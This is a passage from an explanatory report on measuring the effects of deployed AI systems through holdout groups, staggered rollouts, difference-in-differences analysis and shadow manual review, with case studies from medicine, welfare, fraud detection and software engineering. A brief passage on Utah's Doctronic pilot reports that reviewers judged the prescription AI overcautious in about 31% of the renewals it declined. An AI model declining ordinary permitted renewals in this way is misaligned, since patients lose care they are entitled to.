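Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to ASPRE, a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Doctors can use the score to decide who should take preventive aspirin. They assume 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N is 400,000. The best holdout size is 12,684 pregnancies, about 3% of the total, and they recommend around 12,000. They would hold these out late in the five years, so that the data are recent when the new score comes into use.

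The expected risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354% in the holdout and 2.034% among women whose doctors use the updated score. This difference means about 41 additional cases in the holdout, out of 8,177 expected across all 400,000 pregnancies. If no doctor had a score, the expected total would be about 9,400. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers did not have the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score improves with more training. Total harm changes little when the holdout is close to the best size, but it can rise quickly if the holdout is much too small.

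A hospital cannot avoid a holdout by retraining on patients who had a score but received no treatment, because the score helped determine who went untreated. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also consider it impractical to record doctors' responses in enough detail to correct for them in most complex settings. They prove that in a large population, if risks drift gradually and a few other conditions hold, a holdout of suitable size performs almost as well as having untreated data without withholding the score from anyone. Naive updating and never updating both perform worse.

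The best holdout size for retraining the model may be too small for measuring its effect. With 12,684 pregnancies in the holdout, a standard test would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference between 2.354% and 2.034%.

Contamination also matters less for retraining. Doctors who have learned from the score which signs to look for may apply that knowledge to patients who have no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat this as one more gradual change in practice, which the next model can learn from the holdout. If the hospital also wants to measure the score's effect, it could reduce contamination by having different doctors treat the two groups.

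### Who can fairly be held out?

A patient in the holdout may reasonably object that their doctor could have had useful information and did not. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout puts only a small group at a disadvantage, whereas a model that nobody can safely update becomes inaccurate for everyone. This reply compares total harm, which does not settle whether a hospital may disadvantage particular patients to benefit others.

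Doctors may let chance decide a patient's treatment when the profession does not know which option is better, a state called clinical equipoise. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that a holdout group lacks this usual justification for a randomised trial once the hospital knows that its model helps. The objection is weaker while a system's effect is unknown, because either group could be better off. If the system causes a rare harm, the people in the holdout escape it.

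Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a model trained on them may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Choosing individuals at random avoids this bias, but it assigns patients without their consent. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random gives everyone in one place the same care, but care then differs between places, and a few unusual districts could distort the data.

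Chislett and colleagues think that a holdout without consent can be defensible if going without a score exposes nobody to immediate serious harm, the patients are not in a vulnerable state, and they have access to the same treatments as everyone else. SPARRA, a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland over the coming year, might meet these conditions, because GPs have time to act and plenty of other information. The Epic Sepsis Model, which updates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, would not meet them even if patients consented, because a missed warning could be fatal. Chislett and colleagues also warn that holdouts without consent could damage trust in the health service, and say that any scheme must take account of what patients and clinicians think.

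By these standards, the benefits office could probably hold out routine claims but not emergency payments to people who cannot afford food. After recording the outcome of a held-out claim, it can also run the system's checks and pay the difference to anyone it underpaid, a remedy that hospitals often lack.

### Letting through payments that a model would block

Selective labels also arise when a model blocks payments, because the company never learns which of them were fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe dealt with this in an early version of its fraud detection. A new model trained a year after the first appeared much worse. The first model had been blocking suspicious payments all year, so the new one had to learn from the payments that were left.

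Stripe solved the problem by letting through a small random share of the payments its model would have blocked. In Manapat's example, the model scores a million payments, and 100,000 of them exceed the blocking threshold of 50. The company lets 5% of those proceed, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 payments above the threshold, so an estimated 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the threshold and go through as normal. The model therefore detects about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

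Releasing every kind of blocked payment at the same rate wastes money on near-certain fraud. Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least sure, and very few near the maximum score of 100. If p is a payment's own probability of going through, then

estimated number of frauds = the sum of 1 ÷ p over all frauds that went through.

A fraud with a 20% chance of release counts five times, and a fraud below the threshold counts once. The company can use the same weighted records to train its next model or to test a threshold it has never used. But a payment with a one-in-1,000 chance of release counts 1,000 times, so a few such payments can change the result. Releasing more payments makes the estimate steadier but increases fraud losses, which the company can limit with a monthly budget.

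Random release compares the model with no blocking at all, but not with the fraud checks that shops used before they had it. Comparing the model with those checks would require a random group of shops that still use them. Tax and welfare agencies check some cases at random to fill a related gap, the fraud among cases that their models do not flag.

### Why long holdouts rarely last

Online companies run thousands of experiments a year, but most are short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants agreed that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. They also said companies usually reserve long holdouts for their most important changes, because holdouts burden engineers and withhold improvements from some users.

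A short test can get the direction of a long-term effect wrong. In one experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the rules that reduce low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Participants at the workshop thought such reversals were rare. At Netflix, for instance, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. But two months can be too short to judge the size of an effect. On the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between two months and one year.

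The AI system may also change during a long holdout. If the benefits office installs four updates while its holdout is running, the comparison gives the combined effect of the whole series, not the effect of the current version. Sigerson and colleagues list separating the two as an open problem.

On a social network, a holdout can also reduce the effect on everyone else. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that work between two connected users only if neither is in the holdout. With 10% of users held out, the others have the feature on about 90% of their connections. If the effect grows in proportion to the number of connections with the feature, a small test would measure about 90% of the full effect. Analysts who know the size of the holdout can correct for this.

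Some holdouts fail because nobody decided what they were for. *SQR* (2018), a guide to introducing new online features, observed that companies usually left long-term holdouts running and eventually ended them without learning anything. It advised starting a holdout only with a clear objective, such as finding out whether users' responses change over time.

Good results also create pressure to end a holdout. At UCLA Health in California, software randomly decided whether doctors saw a warning when they reordered a diabetes blood test too soon. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* reports that the warning greatly reduced unnecessary tests. When the planned three months ended, the hospital turned off the random assignment and showed the warning every time. This spares patients needless tests and saves thousands of dollars a month, but it leaves no control group to check whether doctors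 still heed the warning a year later. An organisation that needs a long-term answer should agree, before the first results arrive, on the end date and the grounds for stopping early.

### Estimating the effect after a test has ended

Companies that have already ended a test can try to reconstruct the control group. Nassiri, Bayati and Cooprider (2025) tested one way of doing this in work at Amazon, described in *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting*. The method requires customers, products or other units that the change did not affect. For each affected unit, the analyst finds unaffected ones with similar characteristics. The analyst then fits a statistical model of how the affected unit's past results moved with theirs, and uses it to predict how the affected unit would have performed after the launch without the change.

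The researchers tested the method on six large past experiments by comparing its estimates with results obtained using real control groups. The estimates matched the direction and statistical significance of all six effects, but not always their size. In one experiment the measured effect was 0.17, but the method estimated 0.31 using recent data and 0.42 using data that were three months old. With the older data, it also estimated an effect of −0.37 in the control group, where there was none.

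The errors arose because building a model to predict accurately often means allowing some systematic error in order to reduce random error. When the researchers chose models using a measure that gave more weight to systematic error, the estimates became 0.20 with recent data and 0.16 with older data, and the false effect disappeared.

This result is promising for the first few months after a launch. However, Nassiri and colleagues tested older data in only one experiment, and they chose the penalty's strength by what worked best in their own experiments. The method also can't help an office that has put all its claims through the system, because no unaffected claims are left.

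### Today's staff in today's workflow

A holdout keeps some claims away from the system, but the people who decide them still work in an office that has reorganised around it. On launch day, the held-out claims go to caseworkers who were checking every claim by hand the week before, so the holdout shows roughly how the office would perform if it had never adopted the system. Two years later, if 20 caseworkers share 500 held-out claims a year, each handles 25, or about one a fortnight, and gets little practice at the old method.

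By then, comparing the holdout with the other claims has become the switch-off comparison, even though random assignment still makes the two groups of claims alike. With the error rates used earlier, the holdout's rate has risen from 8% to 12%, and the measured effect from two percentage points to six. The 500 held-out claims now lead to 30 extra errors a year instead of ten.

The rise in the holdout's error rate alone doesn't show how much of its old ability the office has lost, because harder claims would also raise that rate. Harder claims would probably raise the error rate with the system too, but an update that improved the system could offset that increase.

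The office could slow the change by giving all the held-out claims to a small team that never uses the system and follows the old procedure. Its members would stay in practice and have less opportunity to learn from the system's flags. But one or two people can probably handle 500 claims a year, so the result would depend heavily on who they were. The office would also have to train their successors and maintain the old forms and software for 5% of its work.

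A holdout group kept for retraining remains useful when staff and workflow change. Today's doctors will use the retrained score, so it should estimate the risk patients would face under today's care if doctors had no score. The holdout can therefore keep supplying sound training data long after it has stopped showing whether adoption was worthwhile.

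## What can a staggered rollout show before the last site joins?

A **staggered rollout** introduces a system at different sites on different dates, so the sites still waiting can serve as controls for those already using it. Unlike the caseworkers in a long-running holdout, people at the waiting sites still do all their work by the old process, so they stay practised at it. Comparing the two groups therefore comes close to the never-adopted comparison, but only until the last site joins.

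Suppose the benefits agency has four offices and moves one of them to the AI system each quarter.

| Office | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | old process | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| East | old process | old process | AI | AI | AI |
| South | old process | old process | old process | AI | AI |
| West | old process | old process | old process | old process | AI |

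In quarter 2 the agency can compare one office that uses the system with three that do not. By quarter 4 only West still follows the old process, and from quarter 5 no office does. The agency can therefore measure the system's effect for at most three quarters, at North, and the last of those estimates depends on a single control office. If caseworkers need two years to reorganise around the system, the comparison ends long before they finish.

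### Drawing lots for the order

If the agency picks the order of the offices at random, the rollout becomes a **stepped-wedge trial**, named after the staircase in the table. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) reviews 12 such trials, some still at the planning stage. It gives two main reasons for choosing the design. Organisers may expect the intervention to do more good than harm and not want to withhold it from anyone, or may be unable to deliver it everywhere at once.

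A guide for medical researchers, *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, disputes the first reason. It argues that without clinical equipoise (uncertainty among experts about which option is better), wanting to measure an effect does not justify making some sites wait. The second reason is sounder, because if the agency can train only one office a quarter, three offices have to wait anyway, and drawing lots only decides which ones. The guide considers such a trial better evidence than most non-randomised evaluations.

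Randomising the order in which offices join makes only same-quarter comparisons between offices fair, not before-and-after comparisons within one office. In the table, most results from the old process come from early quarters and most results with AI come from late ones. If a simpler claim form reduced errors everywhere in quarter 3, pooling all the quarters would credit the AI system with a reduction that the form caused.

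### Subtracting one change from another

Whether or not the order is random, the usual way to analyse a staggered rollout is **difference-in-differences**. It subtracts the change at a site without the system from the change at a site that got it:

effect = (North after − North before) − (West after − West before).

If North's error rate falls from 8% to 6% while West's falls from 9% to 8.5%, the estimated effect is −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 percentage points. The two offices do not need to start at the same error rate, because the subtraction removes any constant difference between them.

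The method does require **parallel trends**: without the system, North's error rate would have changed by the same amount as West's. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, write this assumption as

E[Yᵢₜ(0)] = αᵢ + βₜ.

The left side is the average outcome at site i in period t without the system. It equals a fixed level for the site, αᵢ, plus a shift that is the same for every site in that period, βₜ. Analysts can check whether the offices' outcomes moved in parallel before the rollout, but they cannot observe what North's outcomes would have been afterwards without the system.

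Trends may also be parallel on one scale but not on another. Suppose a new rule raises error rates by a quarter everywhere, from 8% to 10% at one office and from 4% to 5% at another. The first office's rate rises by one percentage point more. If only the first office had just adopted the system, difference-in-differences in percentage points would wrongly count that extra point as an effect of the system.

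Parallel trends become doubtful when the rollout starts with the most prepared offices, because those offices may have good managers who were already reducing errors. If North was improving by half a point a quarter before the system arrived and West was not improving, after two quarters the estimated effect would include a full point of improvement that North would have made anyway. Starting with an office that has just had an unusually bad quarter is also risky, because that office would probably have recovered without the system. Even if the trends are parallel, the estimate applies only to the offices that went first, and less prepared offices may gain less.

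The method also assumes no **anticipation**, meaning that offices do not change their behaviour before their start date. According to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, sites in a stepped-wedge trial would ideally not know when their turn comes, but they often want to know so that they can prepare. Suppose West is due to get the system in quarter 5, so in quarter 4 it stops replacing caseworkers who leave, and its error rate rises from 8% to 9%. North's system then looks one percentage point better in quarter 4, only because West, its control office, got worse. When West joins and its error rate falls to 6%, its improvement looks like three points instead of two.

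Borusyak and colleagues note that analysts can handle anticipation by moving the start date back to when the anticipation began. This also suits the never-adopted comparison. West would have kept hiring if the agency had never bought the system, so the hiring freeze is part of the effect of adoption. The drawback is that West stops being a valid control a quarter earlier.

### Using an early starter as a control

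For many years, analysts usually estimated the effect of a staggered rollout by fitting one equation to all sites and periods:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βₜ + τDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here Dᵢₜ is 1 if site i has the system in period t and 0 otherwise, εᵢₜ is random variation, and τ is meant to be the system's effect. This method, called **two-way fixed effects**, can fail badly if the effect grows with use. The example below shows how many more claims each caseworker settles per day than in month 1.

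| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, which starts in month 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Site B, which starts in month 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that nothing else changed, so every number would have been 0 without the system. The true effect is then +2 in a site's first month of use and +6 in its second. In month 2, with B as the control for A, difference-in-differences gives the right answer:

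(2 − 0) − (0 − 0) = +2.

In month 3, using A as the control for B's start gives

(2 − 0) − (6 − 2) = −2.

The system helped B, but the estimate has the wrong sign. A's caseworkers gained four claims a day that month because they were getting better at using the system, and subtracting their gain from B's assumes that B would have gained as much without the system.

Borusyak and colleagues call these "forbidden comparisons". They show that with two sites and three periods arranged like this, the equation's estimate is

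τ = A's effect in month 2 + ½ × B's effect in month 3 − ½ × A's effect in month 3

= 2 + 1 − 3 = 0.

An analyst would conclude that the system does nothing, although every true effect is positive and their average is 3.3. A larger long-run benefit at A would push the estimate below zero. The estimate is wrong because A's effect grew, and it would have been correct if that effect had stayed at 2. Such growth is likely when staff take months to reorganise their work around a system.

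Econometricians have developed several remedies:

- **Goodman-Bacon (2021)** showed how to break the equation's estimate down into its separate comparisons, so that analysts can see how much weight falls on those that use early starters as controls.
- **Callaway and Sant'Anna**, in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), estimate a separate effect for each group of sites with the same start date, at each later date. The controls are sites that have not yet started or never will. Analysts then average these effects with weights they have chosen openly.
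- **Sun and Abraham**, in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018), also estimate effects separately for each start group. They average the effects at a given length of use according to each group's share of the sites that have used the treatment for that long.

The failure seems to be less common in practice than the example might suggest. Hull (*How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, 2026) used AI agents to reproduce 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers and re-estimate them with newer methods. The estimate changed sign in 12% to 15% of comparisons, often because of chance variation. Hull estimated the probability of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7% to 2.4%. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors 9% or 40% larger on average, depending on the method.

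These figures may be too reassuring for AI rollouts. In Hull's sample, about 40% of the units on average never received the treatment, so there were many valid controls. If an organisation gives the system to every site, forbidden comparisons make up more of the estimate.

### What disappears when the last site joins

None of these remedies can recover A's effect in month 3, because by then every site has the system. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) recommends leaving out such periods because they have no comparison group. In the example, that leaves months 1 and 2, which give a single estimate of +2 after one month of use.

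Let s be the change that would have occurred at each site in month 3 without the system. The system's effect that month is then 6 − s at A and 2 − s at B.

| Change without the system (s) | A's effect after two months of use | B's effect after one month of use |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7 | 3 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |

All three rows fit the data equally well, because the data show only that A's effect is four claims larger than B's. Adding more caseworkers or more claims at the same two sites would not rule out any of the rows.

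An extra assumption can settle the value of s. If the first month of use has the same effect at every site, B's effect must be 2, as A's was, so s is 0 and A's effect is now 6. Borusyak and colleagues warn that analysts who use the usual equations can make such an assumption without noticing, and get a long-run estimate for which no valid comparison exists.

The assumption is especially doubtful for AI, because suppliers often update models between waves. If B started with a better version whose first-month effect was 3, then s was −1 and A's true effect was 7, not 6. B's staff may also have learned from A's mistakes. Within one site, it is just as hard to separate the effects of practice and updates. If North's third quarter with the system is also its first with a new version, either practice or the new version could explain an improvement.

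The agency could freeze the model until the last office joins, though this would delay improvements. It could at least record which version handled each claim and compare offices that started with the same version. Spacing the start dates further apart would allow more time to compare offices with and without the system, and a permanent holdout group would allow that comparison to continue after the rollout.

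### Indiana's welfare automation

In Indiana's rollout, the last sites never joined. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process applications for SNAP, cash aid to poor families, and Medicaid, which pays medical costs for people on low incomes. The new system automated processing but did not use machine learning. Online forms, scanned documents and remote call centres replaced face-to-face help from local caseworkers, while the state still made the final decision on who was eligible.

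Indiana's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May. It replaced each family's own caseworker with operators who took tasks from a computerised queue, so people spoke to someone different each time they called. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. One missing document could lead to a denial, and denial notices did not say what was wrong. Operators sometimes recommended denying an application early just to make their processing times look better. Indiana halted the rollout in January 2009, after 59 of its 92 counties had joined, and ended the contract that December.

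*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compares enrolment in the automated counties with enrolment in counties that never joined. It leaves out the two most populous counties, which were too different from the automated ones to be good controls.

| Programme | Effect on enrolment after one year | Difference four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP | −15% | −3%, not statistically significant |
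| Cash aid | −24% | recovered |
| Medicaid | −4% | −2% |

The differences between programmes seem to come mainly from how often people had to prove their eligibility again. Families on cash aid had to do so every six months, while most people on Medicaid did so once a year. New enrolments fell by a similar amount in all three programmes, but the rate at which people left rose most for cash aid and hardly at all for Medicaid.

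A before-and-after comparison would have missed much of the harm because the second and third waves coincided with the start of the Great Recession, when more people were applying for food aid. In the counties in those waves, the share of people receiving SNAP fell by 3% or less in the six months after automation. Enrolment rose in the other counties over the same months, and that rise indicates how much higher enrolment would probably have been in the automated counties without automation.

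The conclusion also depends on which outcome is measured. The share of SNAP cases with overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, so an evaluator who looked only at overpayments could have called the system a success. But Wu and Meyer found that the people who dropped out at renewal in the automated counties were poorer and more often disabled than those who dropped out elsewhere. New recipients also tended to be needier than before, so the system seems to have deterred better-off people from applying and pushed out poorer recipients at renewal.

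#### How good were the control counties?

Indiana avoided its most populous counties at first rather than choosing counties at random, so the automated counties were smaller, poorer and more rural than the rest. Still, SNAP enrolment in the two groups had followed parallel paths for 18 years before the rollout, through several recessions and expansions of the programme.

Forbidden comparisons made little difference to Wu and Meyer's estimate. Using Goodman-Bacon's method, they found that 82% to 87% of the estimate came from comparisons with counties that never joined, and 8% to 11% from comparisons between waves. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gave similar results.

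The later waves lost fewer recipients than the first. Wu and Meyer suggest that counties in these waves may have prepared for problems they saw coming, or may have lost fewer recipients because they spent less time under the system before IBM's contract ended. The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so the first wave's losses are not a reliable basis for estimating what would have happened if the rollout had continued.

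Wu and Meyer also checked programmes that IBM did not handle. Enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by a statistically significant 2% to 3% in the automated counties. One explanation is a **spillover**, an effect on people or services outside the system. Before automation, caseworkers may have told applicants about the programme when they met face to face. Another explanation is that the two groups of counties were changing differently for other reasons, which would weaken the main result. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare barely changed, which makes a general difference in trends less likely.

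The unfinished rollout made the long-run results possible. The three waves started within seven months of each other. If the other 33 counties had joined in the summer of 2008, no county would have served as a control for even a full year, and Wu and Meyer would have had to rely on other states for comparison. They made this comparison for SNAP, using a weighted combination of states, almost entirely Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky, and found a gap of about 10% at its widest. This is smaller than the county estimate, as expected when only part of the state had the system.

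#### Removal did not restore the earlier state

About half of the fall in Medicaid enrolment remained four years after the system ended. Using enrolment at that point to estimate what it would have been without the system would therefore underestimate the damage. Indiana also adopted a hybrid instead of fully restoring its old process. Local offices again decided who was eligible, and people had more chances to meet a caseworker.

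The lasting fall in Medicaid is less certain than the short-run falls in the other programmes. Neighbouring counties joined the rollout together and may have shared other shocks, so Wu and Meyer repeated the analysis treating the state as six regions instead of dozens of counties. The Medicaid results were no longer statistically significant, though a test with only six regions can easily miss a real effect.

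### An AI assistant for customer support

A rollout can also be staggered person by person. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by online chat for a large business software company. An assistant built on the language model GPT-3 suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, because only two people ran the training and the budget for the tool was limited.

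The apparent benefit depends heavily on the comparison. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, a gap of 0.8. But before the assistant arrived, the first group was already resolving 2.0 an hour. After allowing for the month, each agent's experience and differences between individual agents, the researchers estimated a gain of 0.30 issues an hour, or 15%. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%. The most skilled fifth did not become measurably more productive, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

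Managers chose who started when, so they could have favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. To reduce this risk, the researchers repeated the analysis using the date the first person on each agent's team got access, instead of the agent's own date. The fall in chat length was almost the same, and the gain in issues resolved rose to 0.55 an hour. Favouritism within teams therefore probably did not create the benefit, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

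The problem of forbidden comparisons was also small here, because the effect appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed level. Newer estimation methods gave similar results. Agents who started later may have had a more recent version of the model, but they gained about as much in their first month as earlier starters did.

Managers usually sent members of the same team to different training sessions, so people with and without the assistant worked side by side, and contamination may have shrunk the measured gain. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all the other agents.

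#### What happened during software outages

The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, and these outages worked like unplanned trials of taking it away. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the assistant, and almost every chat went without suggestions.

Compared with before the agents had the assistant, chats were 10% to 15% shorter when it was working and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. A chat that used to take 40 minutes would therefore take 34 to 36 minutes with the assistant and 30 to 34 minutes during an outage. A switch-off comparison based on these figures would show no benefit from the assistant, or even a small harm, although adopting it had made agents faster. Deskilling biases the comparison in the opposite direction.

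The reductions during outages were larger for agents who had used the assistant for longer, and did not appear among those who had often ignored its advice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as evidence of learning. But outages were rare, customers may have brought different problems during them, and the estimates are noisy. The researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether agents solved customers' problems. The outages were also too short to show how agents would work after months without the assistant.

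### Microsoft's rollout of coding agents

A staggered rollout is harder to interpret when people choose their own start date. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers direct by typing commands. Use began to grow rapidly in January 2026. The researchers counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project has accepted.

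They first looked at engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January. The control group was a sample of engineers who submitted pull requests but never used either tool. Much as in the Amazon work on tests that had ended, they used a statistical model, fitted to 15 months of earlier data, to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. From January to the end of April, adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted, with a 95% range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

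The researchers tested the method by pretending the rollout had happened in October 2025, when there should have been no effect. The estimated effect was −1.1%, with a range of −10.6% to +8.6%. This suggests the two groups were not already diverging much, but it cannot rule out something that changed for adopters in January. For example, engineers who tried the tools in the first week may have been starting projects that suited the tools.

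A second analysis compared each engineer's output in weeks with and without the tools, which controls for lasting differences between engineers. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used a tool on three days, and 50% more when they used it on five or more. But people may use the tools most in weeks when they have a lot of code to write, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this result as an association, not proof of an effect.

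Other versions of GitHub Copilot had been available to Microsoft's engineers for several years, so the 24% is the gain from adding command-line agents to older AI tools. This is closer to the previous-version comparison than to the never-adopted one. The figure counts changes but does not measure their value, and engineers can raise it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The data cover 16 weeks at one company, Microsoft, which employs the researchers, sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

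Spillovers could bias the result in either direction. Engineers who adopted the tools said they made software and documentation for their teams. This may have helped colleagues in the control group and so made the measured gain too small. But if those colleagues spent more time reviewing the adopters' extra code, they would have written less of their own, and the gain would look too large.

Use of the tools also spread from colleague to colleague. Among engineers who had access to Copilot CLI but not Claude Code, the odds of trying it in a given week were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it as when none had. Similar people often work together, so influence may not explain all of this difference. As use spreads, the engineers who still haven't tried either tool are increasingly those with unusual work, isolated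 teams or a dislike of AI, so they become a poorer guide to what the adopters would have done without the tools.

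## Can a manual process be kept running alongside the system?

Once everyone has the system, no group still waiting for it can serve as a control. An office can still run a **shadow manual process**, in which people decide a sample of cases by hand without seeing the system's output. The office acts only on the system's decisions, so no claimant or patient has to go without the system, as those in a holdout group would. This gives weaker evidence about outcomes, because the office never acts on the manual decisions.

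In a **silent trial**, the system instead runs alongside the manual process before launch, and staff decide every case as before without seeing its output.

| Design | When | Whose decision takes effect | Whose decision stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Before launch | Staff | System |
| Shadow manual process | After launch | System | Staff |
| Holdout group | After launch | Staff, for the held-out cases | System, if the office logs its output |

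A silent trial allows a fair check of the system's predictions because nobody acts on them, so they cannot change the outcomes. It is also a convenient time to measure the old process, which is still handling every case. But a silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the system's advice. Its results also become dated as the supplier updates the model and the cases change, whereas a shadow process can continue for years after launch.

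### Running the shadow process

As with a holdout, a computer should pick the cases at random, because managers might choose doubtful-looking ones, which would inflate the disagreement rate. Staff should get each file as it stood when the system decided the case, with the system's flags, scores and summaries removed. They also need the original documents. If the system interviewed the claimant, staff who see only its notes cannot notice a question it failed to ask.

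When the two decisions differ, a third person decides the case without knowing which decision came from the system. This person should also check some cases where the decisions agree, since both can be wrong. The office then finds out, where it can, what happened to the people concerned, and corrects any mistakes still in effect.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a week and has staff redo 2% of them. That is 20 a week, or about 1,040 a year. If staff disagree with the system on a share p of n cases, the 95% margin of error is about

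1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

With p at 5% and n at 1,040, the margin is 1.3 percentage points, so the true disagreement rate is probably between 3.7% and 6.3%. A single quarter's 260 cases would give a margin of 2.6 points. The yearly sample is large enough to estimate the general level of disagreement but too small to detect changes reliably. If the true rate rose from 5% to 7% the next year, the agency would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

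The margin of error depends on the number of cases redone and hardly at all on the percentage. At 2%, the benefits office with 10,000 claims a year would redo only 200, which gives a margin of three percentage points. It would have to redo about one claim in ten to match the larger agency's margin.

If ten caseworkers share 20 cases a week, each handles two. That may be too little practice to maintain their skills, as in a long-running holdout. Giving all 20 cases to two people would help, but the results would then depend heavily on those two.

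### Disagreement is not error

When a caseworker and the system disagree, either may be wrong. Suppose each decision is a simple yes or no, the caseworkers are wrong on 8% of claims and the system on 6%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on

(8% × 94%) + (6% × 92%) ≈ 13% of claims.

Counting every disagreement between the system and the manual process as the system's mistake would give it an error rate more than twice the true one. It would also miss the roughly 0.5% of claims that both got wrong.

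The third person's rulings make the comparison fair. In the agency's sample of 1,040, a 5% disagreement rate means 52 disputed cases. If the third person sides with the system in 32 and with the caseworkers in 20, the system made 12 fewer mistakes, so its error rate was about 1.2 percentage points lower. But with so few disputed cases, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the system and the caseworkers could still be equally accurate.

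Utah has published figures from a similar check. The state lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, and in the first phase a doctor had to authorise every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. The first or second doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals, which means the second doctor approved about two-thirds of those the first had not.

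The 97% approval rate is inflated, however, because second doctors reviewed only the cases that the first had disputed, so their opinions could raise the rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 91 renewals in every 100 that the first approved, and had questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, judged the AI's recommendation instead of making their own decision from scratch, and relied on information that the AI had gathered.

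The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and reviewers thought it was overcautious in 31% of these. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might be an improvement, but if a company adjusts its system until reviewers stop objecting, the system will also copy any mistakes the reviewers tend to make.

Utah reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a better standard than perfect agreement, because competent doctors often differ. But it doesn't show how serious the disagreements are, since doctors might differ mainly over harmless choices while the AI overlooked dangerous ones. The state found that the disputed cases generally carried mild risks, and it has started an independent evaluation.

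### Decisions that nobody carries out

For some decisions, an independent reviewer can find the right answer in the file. If a payslip shows that the benefits office should have paid £412, the reviewer can check both the manual decision and the system's against that figure, whichever took effect. Treatments cannot be compared this way, because a treatment that a doctor chose only for comparison is never given to the patient and so has no outcome.

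Suppose an AI system chooses between two treatments for 1,040 patients, and doctors working in the shadow process would have chosen differently for 52 of them. Ten of the 52 do badly on the treatment the system chose. Under the doctors' choices, anywhere from none to all 52 might have done badly, so the system could have led to anything from ten more bad outcomes to 42 fewer, or between +1.0 and −4.0 percentage points across all the patients. The other 988 would have had the same treatment either way, so their outcomes cannot differ unless the system also changed something else, such as how quickly treatment began.

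These limits may help show whether the system has done great harm. To narrow them, the hospital could choose the treatment at random when the system and the doctor differ, provided both options are medically acceptable and the patients consent. This randomised trial would leave out the 988 patients for whom the choice makes no difference, but with 26 patients in each group, it would detect only a large effect.

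### Replacing one of two readers in breast screening

A second human decision has long been routine in breast screening. In many programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists independently interpret each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that some cases then go to a consensus conference or to arbitration. Programmes are short of radiologists, so there is strong interest in having AI do some of the reading.

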